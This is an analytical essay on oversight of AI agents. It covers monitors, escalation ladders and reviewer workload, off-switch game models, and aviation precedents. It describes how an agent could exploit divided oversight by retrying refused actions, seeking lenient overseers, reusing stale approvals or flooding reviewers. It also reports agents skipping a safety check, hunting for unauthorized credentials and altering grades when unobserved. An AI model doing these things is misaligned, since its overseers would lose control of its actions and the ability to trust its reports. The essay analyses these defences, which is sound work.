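For AI agents, whoever controls the monitor also has to be independent. If the supervisor's team can loosen the monitor's settings and is under pressure to finish quickly, the monitor isn't an independent check on that team. The person who confirms the supervisor's overrides also shouldn't report to her or depend on the clean-up being finished.

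A separate reporting line doesn't guarantee that people will listen. Boeing's Starliner spacecraft had serious problems on its first crewed flight in 2024, and investigators found "leadership missepts, and cultural breakdowns" as well as hardware failures (NASA Watch, *Boeing Starliner*, 2026). Roberto, who studied the Columbia accident, thinks many of the same problems contributed to Starliner's failure, including a culture in which technical experts found it hard to dissent or report bad news (*NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, 2026).

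POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a watchdog's review of dissent channels in US agencies, found few public cases in which a dissent had led to change. It distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement from those that investigate it and reach a conclusion. An escalation ladder has to be the second kind. An operator can check whether it works by counting how often the higher arbiters reverse a decision. If they never do, they may just be approving whatever reaches them.

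### How many reviewers the ladder needs

The minimum number of human reviewers is

disputes per hour × minutes per review / 60

Suppose a company runs 100 agents, and each sends 50 actions an hour to a monitor. At the error rates used earlier, the monitor flags about 24 of these 5,000 actions. If every flag contests an action a supervisor approved, and each review takes ten minutes, each hour's flags take 240 minutes to review, enough to keep four people busy without a break.

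Four reviewers wouldn't be enough, because disputes arrive irregularly and the queue would keep growing. Under the standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and widely varying review times, a dispute would wait 5.5 minutes on average with five reviewers and 1.4 minutes with six. Keeping six on duty around the clock would take about 25 people working 40 hours a week.

A single supervisor reaches her limit suddenly. The table uses the same assumptions, with ten minutes per review on average:

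| Disputes per hour | Share of her time | Average wait | Still waiting after 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10 minutes | Almost none |
| 4.5 | 75% | 30 minutes | 0.2% |
| 5.4 | 90% | 90 minutes | 8% |
| 5.7 | 95% | 190 minutes | 29% |

At 5.7 disputes an hour, over a quarter would wait in the queue so long that they reached her four-hour limit and passed to the next person, even if they were easy. AWS therefore advises operators to monitor the length of the queue.

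She could keep up by spending less time on each dispute, but her reviews would probably get worse. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent almost twice as long on the hidden defects they caught as on those they missed. She could do 96 five-minute reviews in an eight-hour day, but Anthropic's testers had become noticeably worse by their 50th prompt. Neither study tested overloaded reviewers on flagged actions, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but an operator shouldn't plan on doubling her speed without losing accuracy.

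### Does a ladder only move the bottleneck?

One objection to escalation ladders is that they move the bottleneck to people who are even harder to replace. Suppose automated arbiters and supervisors settle most disputes, leaving the server's owner with two a day that take her an hour each. She can manage that, but if the company runs ten times as many agents, she gets twenty a day, which is more than she can decide. The ladder reduces her load by a constant factor, and the number of agents can easily grow by more than that.

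A ruling can become a rule for later cases. After the third dispute about old branches, the owner might decide that agents may delete any branch that nobody has changed for a year, if its contents exist elsewhere and the server keeps a copy for a month. A program can check these conditions, so similar disputes no longer need to go to a person. A ruling that forty particular branches were idle on Wednesday can't become a rule, because it is only a fact about one day.

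Only someone with authority over all the future cases a rule would cover should make that rule. The supervisor can make one for her own branches but not for the whole server. The rule should also have an expiry date, and someone should check a sample of the actions it allows, because a mistaken rule may lose a branch in every clean-up, whereas a mistaken ruling on a single case loses only one.

Rules reduce the work of reviewing by less than they reduce the number of disputes. Suppose they settle 60% of the 24 disputes an hour, and that these are the easy ones, which would have taken a little over three minutes each. The other 40% take 20 minutes each, so 192 of the original 240 minutes of reviewing remain, a reduction of only a fifth. If the company can't find enough reviewers for the rest, it can run fewer agents or make more of their actions reversible.

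## How can an agent exploit disagreement among its overseers, and what prevents it?

Each arbiter on an escalation ladder who can approve the deletion of the forty branches can also approve it by mistake. An agent that can appeal each refusal to the next arbiter therefore has more chances to get a wrong approval than an agent with one overseer.

Divided oversight leaves four gaps:

- An agent may take its request to the most lenient overseer.
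- It may present an old approval as covering a new action.
- It may ask again until a verdict changes.
- It may raise so many disputes that reviewers stop reading them.

Tired reviewers cause the last problem. The others arise when one overseer doesn't know what another has refused, or exactly what the supervisor approved.

### Eagerness and intent

An agent can use these gaps without meaning to. Anthropic gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager to help, it makes an honest mistake, it follows instructions that an attacker planted in something it read, or it pursues a goal of its own.

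Anthropic has seen agents act overeagerly in real sessions. In one example adapted from its incident log, a deployment failed a safety check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check. In another, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials without asking anyone. Either agent could have acted this way without wanting to defeat its overseers, just by treating a refusal as another error to get past to finish the task. Trębacz and colleagues expect any agent optimized to complete tasks to face this pressure to work around refusals, which is one reason OpenAI gives the approval decision to a separate model.

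There is less evidence of deliberate exploitation. In its description of auto mode, Anthropic wrote that it tests every new model for pursuing goals of its own, but didn't currently see this in practice. OpenAI watches for attempts by Codex to game its reviewer, but Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many attempts it has found. In the peer-preservation experiments, some models changed grades when they seemed to believe nobody was watching, though the situations were designed to bring out such behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July got around their isolation during an evaluation, but they didn't play one reviewer off against another.

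An operator often can't tell from a log of actions whether an agent is overeager or deceiving its reviewers. The defences below work in either case because they block the action, but the right follow-up depends on which it is. A clearer refusal may be enough for an overeager agent, while a deceptive one should be paused altogether. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning may not help with overeagerness, because there is no hostile reasoning to find.

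Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

### What repeated attempts add up to

Claude Code's monitor missed 17% of the overeager actions in Anthropic's test. Suppose that every attempt at a harmful action had an independent 17% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds would be

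1 − (1 − 0.17)ᵏ

For three attempts, this is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%.

Real attempts aren't independent. Anthropic's 17% is a share of 52 different actions, not the chance that a refused action will pass on a second try. If the monitor always gives the same verdict on the same command, retrying it gains the agent nothing. Retrying probably does help, but less than it would if attempts were independent, because some harmful actions are much easier to mistake for harmless ones. The last column of the table assumes that half of the harmful actions have a 2% chance of passing on each attempt and the other half have a 32% chance, which also averages 17%.

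| Attempts | Independent | Same verdict every time | Some actions easier to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 31% | 17% | 29% |
| 3 | 43% | 17% | 37% |
| 5 | 61% | 17% | 48% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% | 58% |

The chance of passing can also rise with each attempt. Claude Code and Codex usually give the agent some reason for a refusal so that it can look for a safer route, but the agent may use that reason to find a version that only looks safer. If the chance rose from 17% to 25% and then to 35%, at least one of the three attempts would pass about 60% of the time.

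Using reviewers with different weaknesses makes disagreement easier to exploit if any one of them can approve the action. If three independent monitors each miss 17% of harmful actions and all three must approve, only 0.5% get through. If one approval is enough, the same monitors let through 43%. An operator who adds reviewers therefore has to ensure that a new reviewer's approval alone can't override an earlier refusal.

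A limit on refusals helps, but it doesn't bring the risk back to 17%. If the system calls a person after three refusals in a row, the agent has still had three attempts. The reviewers also need to share one count of refusals. If the lead agent and two subagents each ask to delete the branches and are each refused once, three separate counters would each show one refusal, although the system has refused the same deletion three times.

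Limiting the total number of refusals across all agents would be too strict. If 20 agents each take 500 harmless actions that need review, a false alarm rate of 0.4% produces about 40 refusals, so a shared limit of 20 would stop work even though no agent had misbehaved. It is better to count refusals separately for each outcome, whichever agent asked for it.

### Approvals for one exact action

Claude Code's monitor sometimes accepts an approval that doesn't cover the action, and Anthropic couldn't fix this by rewording the monitor's instructions. It therefore makes sense for the monitor's model to make only part of the decision about whether an approval covers an action.

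When the supervisor approves the deletion, software can store the exact command, the names of the forty branches, the latest change on each, and a time when the approval expires. Just before the command runs, the software compares the command and the current state of the branches with the stored record. If a forty-first branch has appeared, or a colleague has added work to one of the forty, the approval no longer applies. After the command runs, the software marks the approval as used so that it can't be reused.

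Requiring a new approval for each command means the supervisor gets more questions. If a deletion of 40 branches fails after 17 because the network drops, the agent needs another approval to delete the remaining 23. A supervisor who had to approve each branch separately would answer 40 prompts and probably read very few of them, so each approval should cover the whole list.

A looser approval can set limits instead of naming every action. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, proposed a written "scope of autonomy" with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. Every scope had to include a timer, after which the agent would stop until someone confirmed a new scope. In one example, before spending anything, an agent booking a business trip proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. The supervisor in the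 branch case could similarly allow the agent, until Friday, to delete up to forty branches that nobody has changed for a year.

Software can check numbers and dates like these without interpreting anyone's wishes. But she hasn't read the list, so she is relying on her limits to exclude every branch she would want to keep. OpenAI also warned against making the scope too narrow, because users who must confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything.

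### Reviewers that don't read the agent's case

Anthropic hides the agent's messages from Claude Code's monitor to keep the agent from persuading it. In tests, a monitor that saw the agent's messages and command output did worse on the overeager cases. Anthropic suspects that the extra text was harder to follow and gave the agent more chance to influence the verdict. A version that hid the user's messages as well as the agent's missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The test had only 52 cases, so small differences between versions could be due to chance.

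A reviewer that reads less has less evidence for judging an action. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster and chose the job with the closest name. A monitor that receives only the command to cancel that job can't tell whether the agent found the job in a search or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better protection against planted instructions.

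Auto-review, the reviewer in Codex, reads the agent's visible updates. OpenAI had people and AI systems attack it to look for weaknesses, and Trębacz and colleagues report that the attacks exposed cases in which it could be misled into allowing commands the user hadn't approved. They don't attribute these failures to the updates, so the finding doesn't show whether a reviewer that reads them is easier to mislead than one that doesn't. OpenAI is working on fixes.

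The operator could still use some of the information in the agent's reasoning by having a second monitor read it. This monitor could raise a flag but not approve anything or cancel another monitor's flag. The agent might talk it out of raising a flag, but would gain no approval by doing so. Anthropic considers monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning complementary, because a model may hide its reasons while its action breaks a rule, or reveal its reasons while its action looks harmless. The operator would have to pay for a second review and deal with its false alarms.

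### Checks when work changes hands

Delegation can make an agent's own idea look like an instruction from the user. If the lead agent tells a subagent to delete the forty branches, the lead's message appears in the subagent's session where a user's message would normally be. A monitor that reads only this session would find a clear, specific request for the deletion.

Claude Code therefore runs a check that can block the delegation before the subagent starts, while the monitor can still compare the task with what the user wrote. A second check runs when the subagent finishes, because an attacker's instructions may have misled it along the way. This check covers everything the subagent did, so it may catch a harmful sequence of steps that looked harmless individually.

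The return check can only trigger a warning. If it finds a problem, Claude Code attaches the warning to the results and passes both to the agent that delegated the work. This preserves useful results when the warning is a false alarm, but it leaves the next decision to an agent that may have caused the problem. If the warning concerns an action that another overseer had refused, the supervisor should receive it too.

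Both checks take time and can be wrong. Checking every small delegation may also discourage people from splitting up tasks, which is often sensible. An operator could limit the return check to subagents that changed something outside their own workspace, but the check would then miss a subagent that only passed on false information.

### Refusals that survive a new wording

An agent can't easily look for a lenient overseer if every overseer can see what the others decided. The shared record should contain the outcome the agent wanted, the verdict, and the reason and evidence for it. Software has to write the record, because an agent could leave out a refusal, even by accident.

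Suppose the monitor has refused to let the agent delete the branches, and a subagent then makes the same request to a different monitor. The software finds the earlier refusal and sends the request to the arbiter for the existing dispute. The arbiter can consider the second monitor's opinion, but that monitor can't approve the deletion alone.

A shared record can make the reviewers less independent. A reviewer who sees that the monitor refused may just agree with it, and the supervisor would then have two verdicts based on one judgment. The software can avoid this by checking the record automatically and showing it to the reviewer only after she has given her own view.

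The refusal also has to cover the outcome, because the agent could otherwise delete the branches with another command, a script or the server's website. Anthropic instructs its monitor to judge an action by its real effect, whatever form it takes. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the monitor is supposed to evaluate what the script does, and it treats a chain of commands as one action.

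It isn't always clear whether two actions have the same outcome. The agent might respond to the refusal by offering to copy each branch to an archive before removing it. The branches would still disappear from the list that colleagues use, but no work would be lost. A refusal broad enough to rule this out would remove one of the main benefits of letting an agent continue, which is that it can find an acceptable alternative. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials it received.

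A mistaken refusal also does more damage once every reviewer knows about it. A false alarm in Claude Code normally makes the agent retry once by another route, but a false alarm on a shared record could block every route until an arbiter corrects it. The best rule is probably to reopen a refusal for new evidence but not for new wording. For example, a report from the server that all forty branches exist elsewhere would count, but a politer explanation of why the project needs a clean-up would not.

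### A budget for disputes

None of this helps if the arbiters stop reading carefully. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, so an agent that raises many trivial disputes, deliberately or not, probably weakens the review of a serious one that follows.

The software can combine requests about the same outcome into one question and limit the number of disputes per task each day. When a task reaches its limit, the disputed actions should stay on hold. If the software approved whatever was left in the queue, an agent could get approvals by making the queue long.

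A limit on questions burdens careful agents too, since one that asks about every unclear instruction could reach the limit before one that guesses. An agent that has reached the limit should therefore still be able to write down its questions for the supervisor to answer together when she has time.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of the agent

These defences try to contain the agent, but both companies also try to train agents that won't exploit a disagreement. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and conduct the company wants from Claude, generally gives Anthropic more authority than operators, the businesses that build on Claude, and gives operators more than users. OpenAI has a stricter order, called the chain of command. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction has an authority level, which determines its priority when instructions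 conflict. OpenAI's own rules come first, then developers' instructions, then users'.

Working on the same project doesn't give one agent authority over another. Under the constitution, Claude doesn't have to follow instructions from agents it doesn't work for, and it should treat a subagent's output as information. Under the 2025 Model Spec, tool outputs and messages from models have no authority unless someone with authority has delegated it to them. If the peer agent reports that the supervisor approved the deletion, the agent has a reason to look for her approval but doesn't yet have it.

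Under the constitution, if text in a user's message claims to come from the operator and nothing verifies this, Claude should normally trust it only as much as it would trust the user. Claude can be less wary if the text asks for more caution. So the agent should check a relayed message that allows the deletion, but it can simply obey one that asks it to wait. A peer could abuse this to delay the work, but a delay usually does much less harm than losing the work.

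The same person may also give conflicting instructions. OpenAI's general rule is that a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, describes an example from the October 2026 version of a user who told the model not to let her order sweets on impulse. If she later asks for a cake without mentioning this, the model should check with her first. If she says she wants it despite her earlier instruction, the model should order it. thezvi would prefer to let people bind themselves more firmly. By analogy, if the supervisor wrote on Monday that the agent must keep the release branches, an instruction on Wednesday to "delete the rest" shouldn't be enough for the agent to remove them.

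Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the October update added explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. According to thezvi, the model should not get around a restriction by delegating the action or achieving the same result indirectly, and it should report any sign that its oversight isn't working. Both rules would apply when one monitor refuses an agent's request and another approves it. The agent may be the only participant that knows about both answers, and it should tell the supervisor about them instead of acting on the approval.

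Anthropic asks Claude to comply with a genuine request from the company to pause, and to express any disagreement openly instead of resisting. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec told models to default to inaction when two of the company's most fundamental rules conflict.

The constitution is less helpful on messages between agents. A lead agent counts as the operator or user of its subagents, so a subagent that follows the constitution will give the lead's instructions considerable weight, even if the lead has misunderstood the supervisor. *Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better* criticizes Anthropic for hardly considering communication between agents. That is a little harsh, since the constitution does cover these roles, but Anthropic expects to provide more detailed guidance.

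### Why conduct rules need a backstop

The companies don't claim that their models always follow these rules. Anthropic warns in the preface to the online edition of *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. OpenAI said in October that its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

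An agent that sincerely tries to follow a rule against exceeding its authorization can still break it by misjudging what the authorization covers. Overeager agents, for example, typically think they are doing what the user wants. An agent influenced by planted instructions may not apply the rule at all, and a scheming agent might follow it only when it expects someone to check. An agent can verify an approval relayed by another agent only against a record that the other agent couldn't have written.

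Small failure rates also add up. Suppose a company's agents receive 200 false or outdated approvals a week from other agents and reject 99% of them, which leaves two a week that they act on. If a separate monitor missed 17% of those, about one would get through every three weeks. The true rate could be higher, because a message that fools the agent may well describe an action that fools the monitor.

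The rules are still worth having, because a monitor can't review everything. An agent that reports an earlier refusal without being asked saves its overseers from having to discover it, even in places they don't watch. An operator can test whether an agent follows the rules by having a peer agent relay an expired approval for a harmless action, then seeing whether the agent checks the record before acting. Passing is weaker evidence if the agent could recognize the test, so the operator should keep the software checks in place even for agents that pass.

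## Should a human always have the last word?

The supervisor might read the monitor's flag, know that one of the forty branches holds a colleague's work from Tuesday, and still want all forty deleted. The agent deletes them if a human always has the last word, but keeps them if the monitor's veto binds her, however sure she is.

Having the last word could mean the power to stop an agent or the power to make it go ahead. Few people would want a monitor or a peer agent to keep an agent running after its supervisor has told it to stop. It is much less clear whether the supervisor should also be able to make the agent go ahead after a monitor has refused, and most of the arguments below are about that.

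### Accountability

Human primacy is the view that a human should be able to override every monitor. One argument for it is that somebody has to answer for the result. If an agent deletes a week of a colleague's work, a monitor can't apologize, pay for the lost time or be fired. It seems fair that whoever takes the blame for the deletion should also decide whether to allow it.

A person who has the last word also needs the means to use it well. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, argue that effective oversight requires a person to know what the agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, control it, and be able to step in before a mistake spreads. In the systems they observed, builders tended to give users ways to step in, such as a pause button, but neglected to help them understand the agent or see what it was doing.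 A user who has only the button may become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure that other people helped cause.

During fieldwork in a biology laboratory, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the true average, so the answer passed the laboratory's test, and the team found the shortcut only when it went through the agent's steps. A supervisor who had the last word but checked only the answer would have approved it.

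Passi and Singh studied only a few settings, where they documented how hard the checking is. They present misplaced blame as a risk but don't count how often it happens. Even so, if the supervisor is accountable for an override, the people who built and deployed the agent also have a duty to give her the means to make a good one.

On that view, responsibility for an override depends on how it came about:

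- The supervisor answers for it if she saw the flag and its reason, had time to check and had the authority to decide.
- Whoever designed the prompt shares the responsibility if it hid the flag or gave her nothing to check.
- Her managers share it if they gave her more disputes than anyone could read.
- The owner of the monitor's rules answers for the damage when a veto that she couldn't lift turns out to be wrong.

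A court might divide the liability differently. But the last case weakens the argument for always giving a human the last word, because a person other than the supervisor can be accountable for a refusal.

### Authority over goals

The agent works for the supervisor, and she is the only one who knows what she wanted from the clean-up. A monitor that could overrule her on that point would replace her goal with its own interpretation of that goal.

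This argument nearly settles the question for the copies on her own machine. A monitor may warn her that she is about to lose work and ask her to confirm, but it has little reason to refuse permanently. The argument doesn't extend to the colleague's branch, because her authority over the agent's goals gives her no authority over other people's work.

She can still delete the branch by typing the command herself if the server lets her, so a veto over the agent may not fully protect the colleague. But she would have to delete it herself, and nobody could later say that the agent misunderstood her.

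### Correcting a faulty monitor

A monitor that nobody can override will repeat its mistakes. Suppose a rule forbids agents to change the live system at weekends, and on a Saturday the agent has a fix for a security hole that attackers are already using. The monitor will block the fix every time the agent asks to apply it, because the rule's author didn't think of this case.

Every monitor therefore needs someone who can overrule it. This doesn't have to be the supervisor whose action it has just refused, and one reason to prefer someone else is that people tend to think a rule is faulty when it stops them. But if the rule's owner can't be reached until Monday, the supervisor has a much stronger claim to overrule the monitor herself. For the veto to bind her, the rule's owner must be able to lift it as quickly as the work requires.

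### Accuracy, speed and other people's losses

Supporters of a binding veto often argue from accuracy. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than human testers did, but in the test by Ji and colleagues, a similar monitor did no better than guessing on ambiguous requests. Accuracy can therefore justify a binding veto only for actions that are plainly dangerous whatever the user meant. Even for those actions, the evidence is incomplete because the testers never saw a flag, whereas a supervisor who wants to override a flag has presumably read it.

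An agent can issue dozens of commands while a human supervisor reads one message, so a monitor has to be able to halt an action without waiting for her. Once the action is on hold, there is usually time to ask her. Speed therefore justifies leaving people out of the decision only when waiting is itself dangerous.

A better argument against always giving a human the last word is that third parties need protection. The deletion gives the supervisor a tidy server but loses her colleague a week of work. Even if she judged the facts perfectly, she might choose a deletion that is bad overall, because someone else would bear the loss.

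The same argument limits the veto. If the colleague says that the branch can be deleted, the veto no longer protects anything and should lapse. A rule that still blocked the deletion after everyone affected had agreed would need some other justification.

### A veto as another human's decision

A binding veto often enforces one human's decision over another's, so describing it as a machine overruling a human is misleading in those cases. For example, software might enforce an administrator's rule that no agent may delete branches on the shared server, even though a supervisor wants forty of them deleted. The supervisor has more recent information, since the administrator wrote the rule without knowing about these branches. But the administrator is responsible for everyone on the server and has no stake in finishing Monday's clean-up.

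The more a monitor has to interpret, the less accurate it is to say that it enforces a human's decision. A rule that matches a pattern of text does what its author wrote, though perhaps not what the author intended. A model applying a prose rule has to decide cases the author never imagined, so it may refuse something no human would have refused. If a model learned from examples and has no written rule, it may be hard to name any person whose decision it is enforcing.

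An operator can test this by showing the refused action to the rule's owner and asking whether the refusal should stand. If the rule has no owner, the veto isn't anyone's decision, and there seems to be little reason for it to bind the supervisor beyond the time needed to find an owner.

Some denials that users can't lift come from rules written by the agent's supplier, so the supplier's staff overrule the customer. This seems reasonable when a rule protects outsiders, but less so when it protects only the customer's own files.

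### The off-switch game

When does it make sense to leave a decision to a person who may be wrong? Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot whose only aim is to do what is best for a human, without knowing exactly what that is. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to her, and it has three options:

1. It can act at once, without giving her the chance to stop it.
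2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can propose the action and wait, and she then either allows it or switches the robot off.

Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for her decision, and she always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone, because it learns something about *U* from her decision.

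Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

This exceeds 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. More generally, if the action is good with probability *q*, where *q* is at least one half, and the possible gain and loss are equal, waiting is better when *e* < 1 − *q*. Since 1 − *q* is the chance that the robot would be wrong to act, it should defer to her whenever she errs less often than it would.

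An agent that is 99% sure of itself should therefore defer only to someone who errs in fewer than 1 case in 100. That may be right if the 99% is justified, but an overconfident agent has a reason to resist the corrections it needs. According to a later paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the original study found that a robot has less incentive to let a human switch it off if it is too certain of what she wants and knows her to be irrational. Making the agent as uncertain as possible isn't a solution either, because it then becomes less useful, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show.

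"The Off-Switch Game" accepts that some people shouldn't have control of the off switch. If a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board, it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off button. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler couldn't tell a fault from a normal turn.

Their model of human error is more generous than the evidence about approvals. It assumes that people err mainly when little is at stake, with the probability of allowing the action given by

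P(allow) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/*β*))

where a larger *β* means a less reliable human. With *β* = 5, she errs about 45% of the time when *U* is 1 or −1 but only 12% of the time when it is 10 or −10. Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands, which looks more like inattention, although they had nothing of their own to lose.

Suppose a human supervisor allows 97% of good actions and 86.4% of bad ones, roughly the approval rates of Claude Code's users and of the testers. Waiting for her decision is then worth 6 × 0.97 − 4 × 0.864, or about 2.4, compared with 2 for not asking. A human who approves almost everything adds little, even if she formally has the last word.

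### When each party knows something different

In the original game the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption, and their example also involves deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has a piece of code that suits only one version, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and refusing to run the code is worth 0:

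| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks permission without saying which code it has, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and allow on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs the older code without asking and seeks permission only for the newer code. So an agent can have a reason to bypass a human even when it shares all her aims and she is perfectly rational.

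Better communication removes the agent's reason not to defer to the human. If the agent tells her which code it has, she can allow the two combinations that work and refuse the others, which is worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one party can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. Passing on only part of it is less reliable, and in some of their examples it makes the agent defer less often than before.

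In the case of the forty branches, the supervisor can decide alone if the monitor tells her everything it found on the server, but not if it gives her only an "allow or deny" prompt. By the same theorem, the monitor could decide alone if she told it exactly what she meant. Sharing information therefore doesn't determine which of them should have the last word. The proof also assumes that both want the same outcome, so it doesn't apply to the case of the colleague.

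### Adding a second overseer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the case of a second human to future work. They also assume that there is only one decision and that answering questions is no burden to the human. If each question lowered her utility by 1, asking would be worthwhile only if she erred less than 30% of the time, rather than 40%. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the game to two agents that interact with a human, which is a different problem from two overseers disagreeing about one agent.

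The numbers from the game can still give a rough idea of what a second overseer changes. Suppose the human errs 30% of the time and a monitor 10%, independently of each other. The action is still good with probability 0.6 and worth 10 if it is. The table shows the average result when a bad action costs 10 and when it costs 100:

| Who decides | A bad action costs 10 | A bad action costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
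| Nobody, and the agent acts | 2.0 | −34.0 |
| The human has the last word | 3.0 | −7.8 |
| The monitor has the last word | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Either can permit the action | 4.3 | −9.0 |
| Either can refuse the action | 3.7 | 2.6 |

When mistakes do little harm, it is best to let the more accurate overseer decide alone. When they do serious harm, it is best to let either overseer block the action. The human then improves the result even though she errs three times as often as the monitor, as long as she can stop the action but can't force it through. If she were more accurate than the monitor, the figures in the second and third rows would swap, but the conclusion would be the same.

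The error rates are invented, and a double veto would help less if the overseers tend to make the same mistakes. In the table, *U* is also treated as a fact that both are trying to discover. If the dispute were about what the human meant, she could hardly be wrong 30% of the time.

### Überlingen

Pilots have had to choose between human and machine instructions with lives at stake. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on both planes. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects other aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. The systems on two aircraft coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

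BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German investigation, found that a controller in Zurich noticed the danger too late and told the Tupolev to descend. Thirty-six seconds before the collision, TCAS instructed the Boeing's crew to descend as well, and they obeyed almost immediately. The Tupolev's system instructed its crew to climb. A timeline in the report's appendix records one crew member saying "It says 'climb'" and another answering that the controller "is guiding us down". The Tupolev kept descending. Learmount, writing for the aviation news site FlightGlobal, notes that the controller repeated his instruction seven seconds after the system's advice, which may have settled the matter for the crew.

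The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. If both had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. If both had followed the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, about 1,100 feet above where they collided. A clear rule about which to follow would probably have prevented this collision, whichever it favored, but the BFU found the international and national rules incomplete and partly contradictory.

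The investigators also looked at the controller's employer, which had for years tolerated the arrangement that left him working alone that night while his colleague rested. Blaming only the controller or the Tupolev's crew would make them the crumple zone that Passi and Singh describe.

Under training guidance from 1997, pilots were already supposed to follow TCAS if a controller's instruction contradicted it. After the accident, the UN's aviation agency, ICAO (2002), urged states to make sure that pilots knew this. ICAO explained that a controller may not know that TCAS has given advice, and that a crew that manoeuvres against the advice may steer into another aircraft that is following its own half of the coordinated advice. A controller's radar also updates more slowly and less accurately than TCAS, according to FlightGlobal. In March, ICAO (2003) adopted an amendment that required airlines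 to have procedures and training for TCAS from that November.

TCAS has only a narrow priority over the controller, although people often cite it as a case of machines outranking humans. On these aircraft, the pilots still flew the manoeuvre. Procedures in the appendix to the ICAO paper require pilots to depart from their course as little as possible, tell the controller, and return to his instructions as soon as the danger has passed. A circular from Malaysia's aviation authority, CAAM, lets them disregard the advice if following it would endanger the aircraft, and ranks warnings about stalling, wind shear and the ground above TCAS. People also agreed on this priority in advance, so it is another case of the people who wrote the rules prevailing over the human on the spot.

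### The Boeing 737 MAX

The machine was wrong in two later accidents. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

Both aircraft had software called MCAS, which was meant to push the nose down if the nose rose dangerously high. It relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down although it was not too high. The pilots corrected this, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. The Lion Air crew countered it more than twenty times before losing control.

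In principle the pilots had the last word, because two switches could cut the power to the motor that MCAS was using. But Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the pilots' manual before the first accident. The Ethiopian crew knew about it and used the switches, but they then had to turn a wheel by hand to raise the nose. At that speed the force of the air made the wheel almost impossible to move, so they couldn't make the override work in time.

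In 2020, the US regulator required changes that limited how MCAS could overrule a crew. The system now compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and weakly enough that the pilots can counter it with the control column alone.

### When a machine should have priority

Suppose a human and a machine give opposite orders and one of them is right. Let *r* be the probability that it is the machine. Let *C*ₘ be the cost of following the machine when the human was right, and *C*ₕ the cost of following the human when the machine was right. By the same reasoning as for the halting threshold, following the machine is better if

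*r* > *C*ₘ / (*C*ₘ + *C*ₕ)

The relevant *r* is the machine's accuracy in disagreements, which can be much lower than its overall accuracy. If the machine errs 1% of the time and the human 10%, independently, then the machine is right and the human wrong in 9.9% of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.9%. The machine is therefore wrong in about one in twelve disagreements. MCAS is a more extreme case. A crew repeatedly raising the nose is evidence that the sensor has failed, but the software did not account for it.

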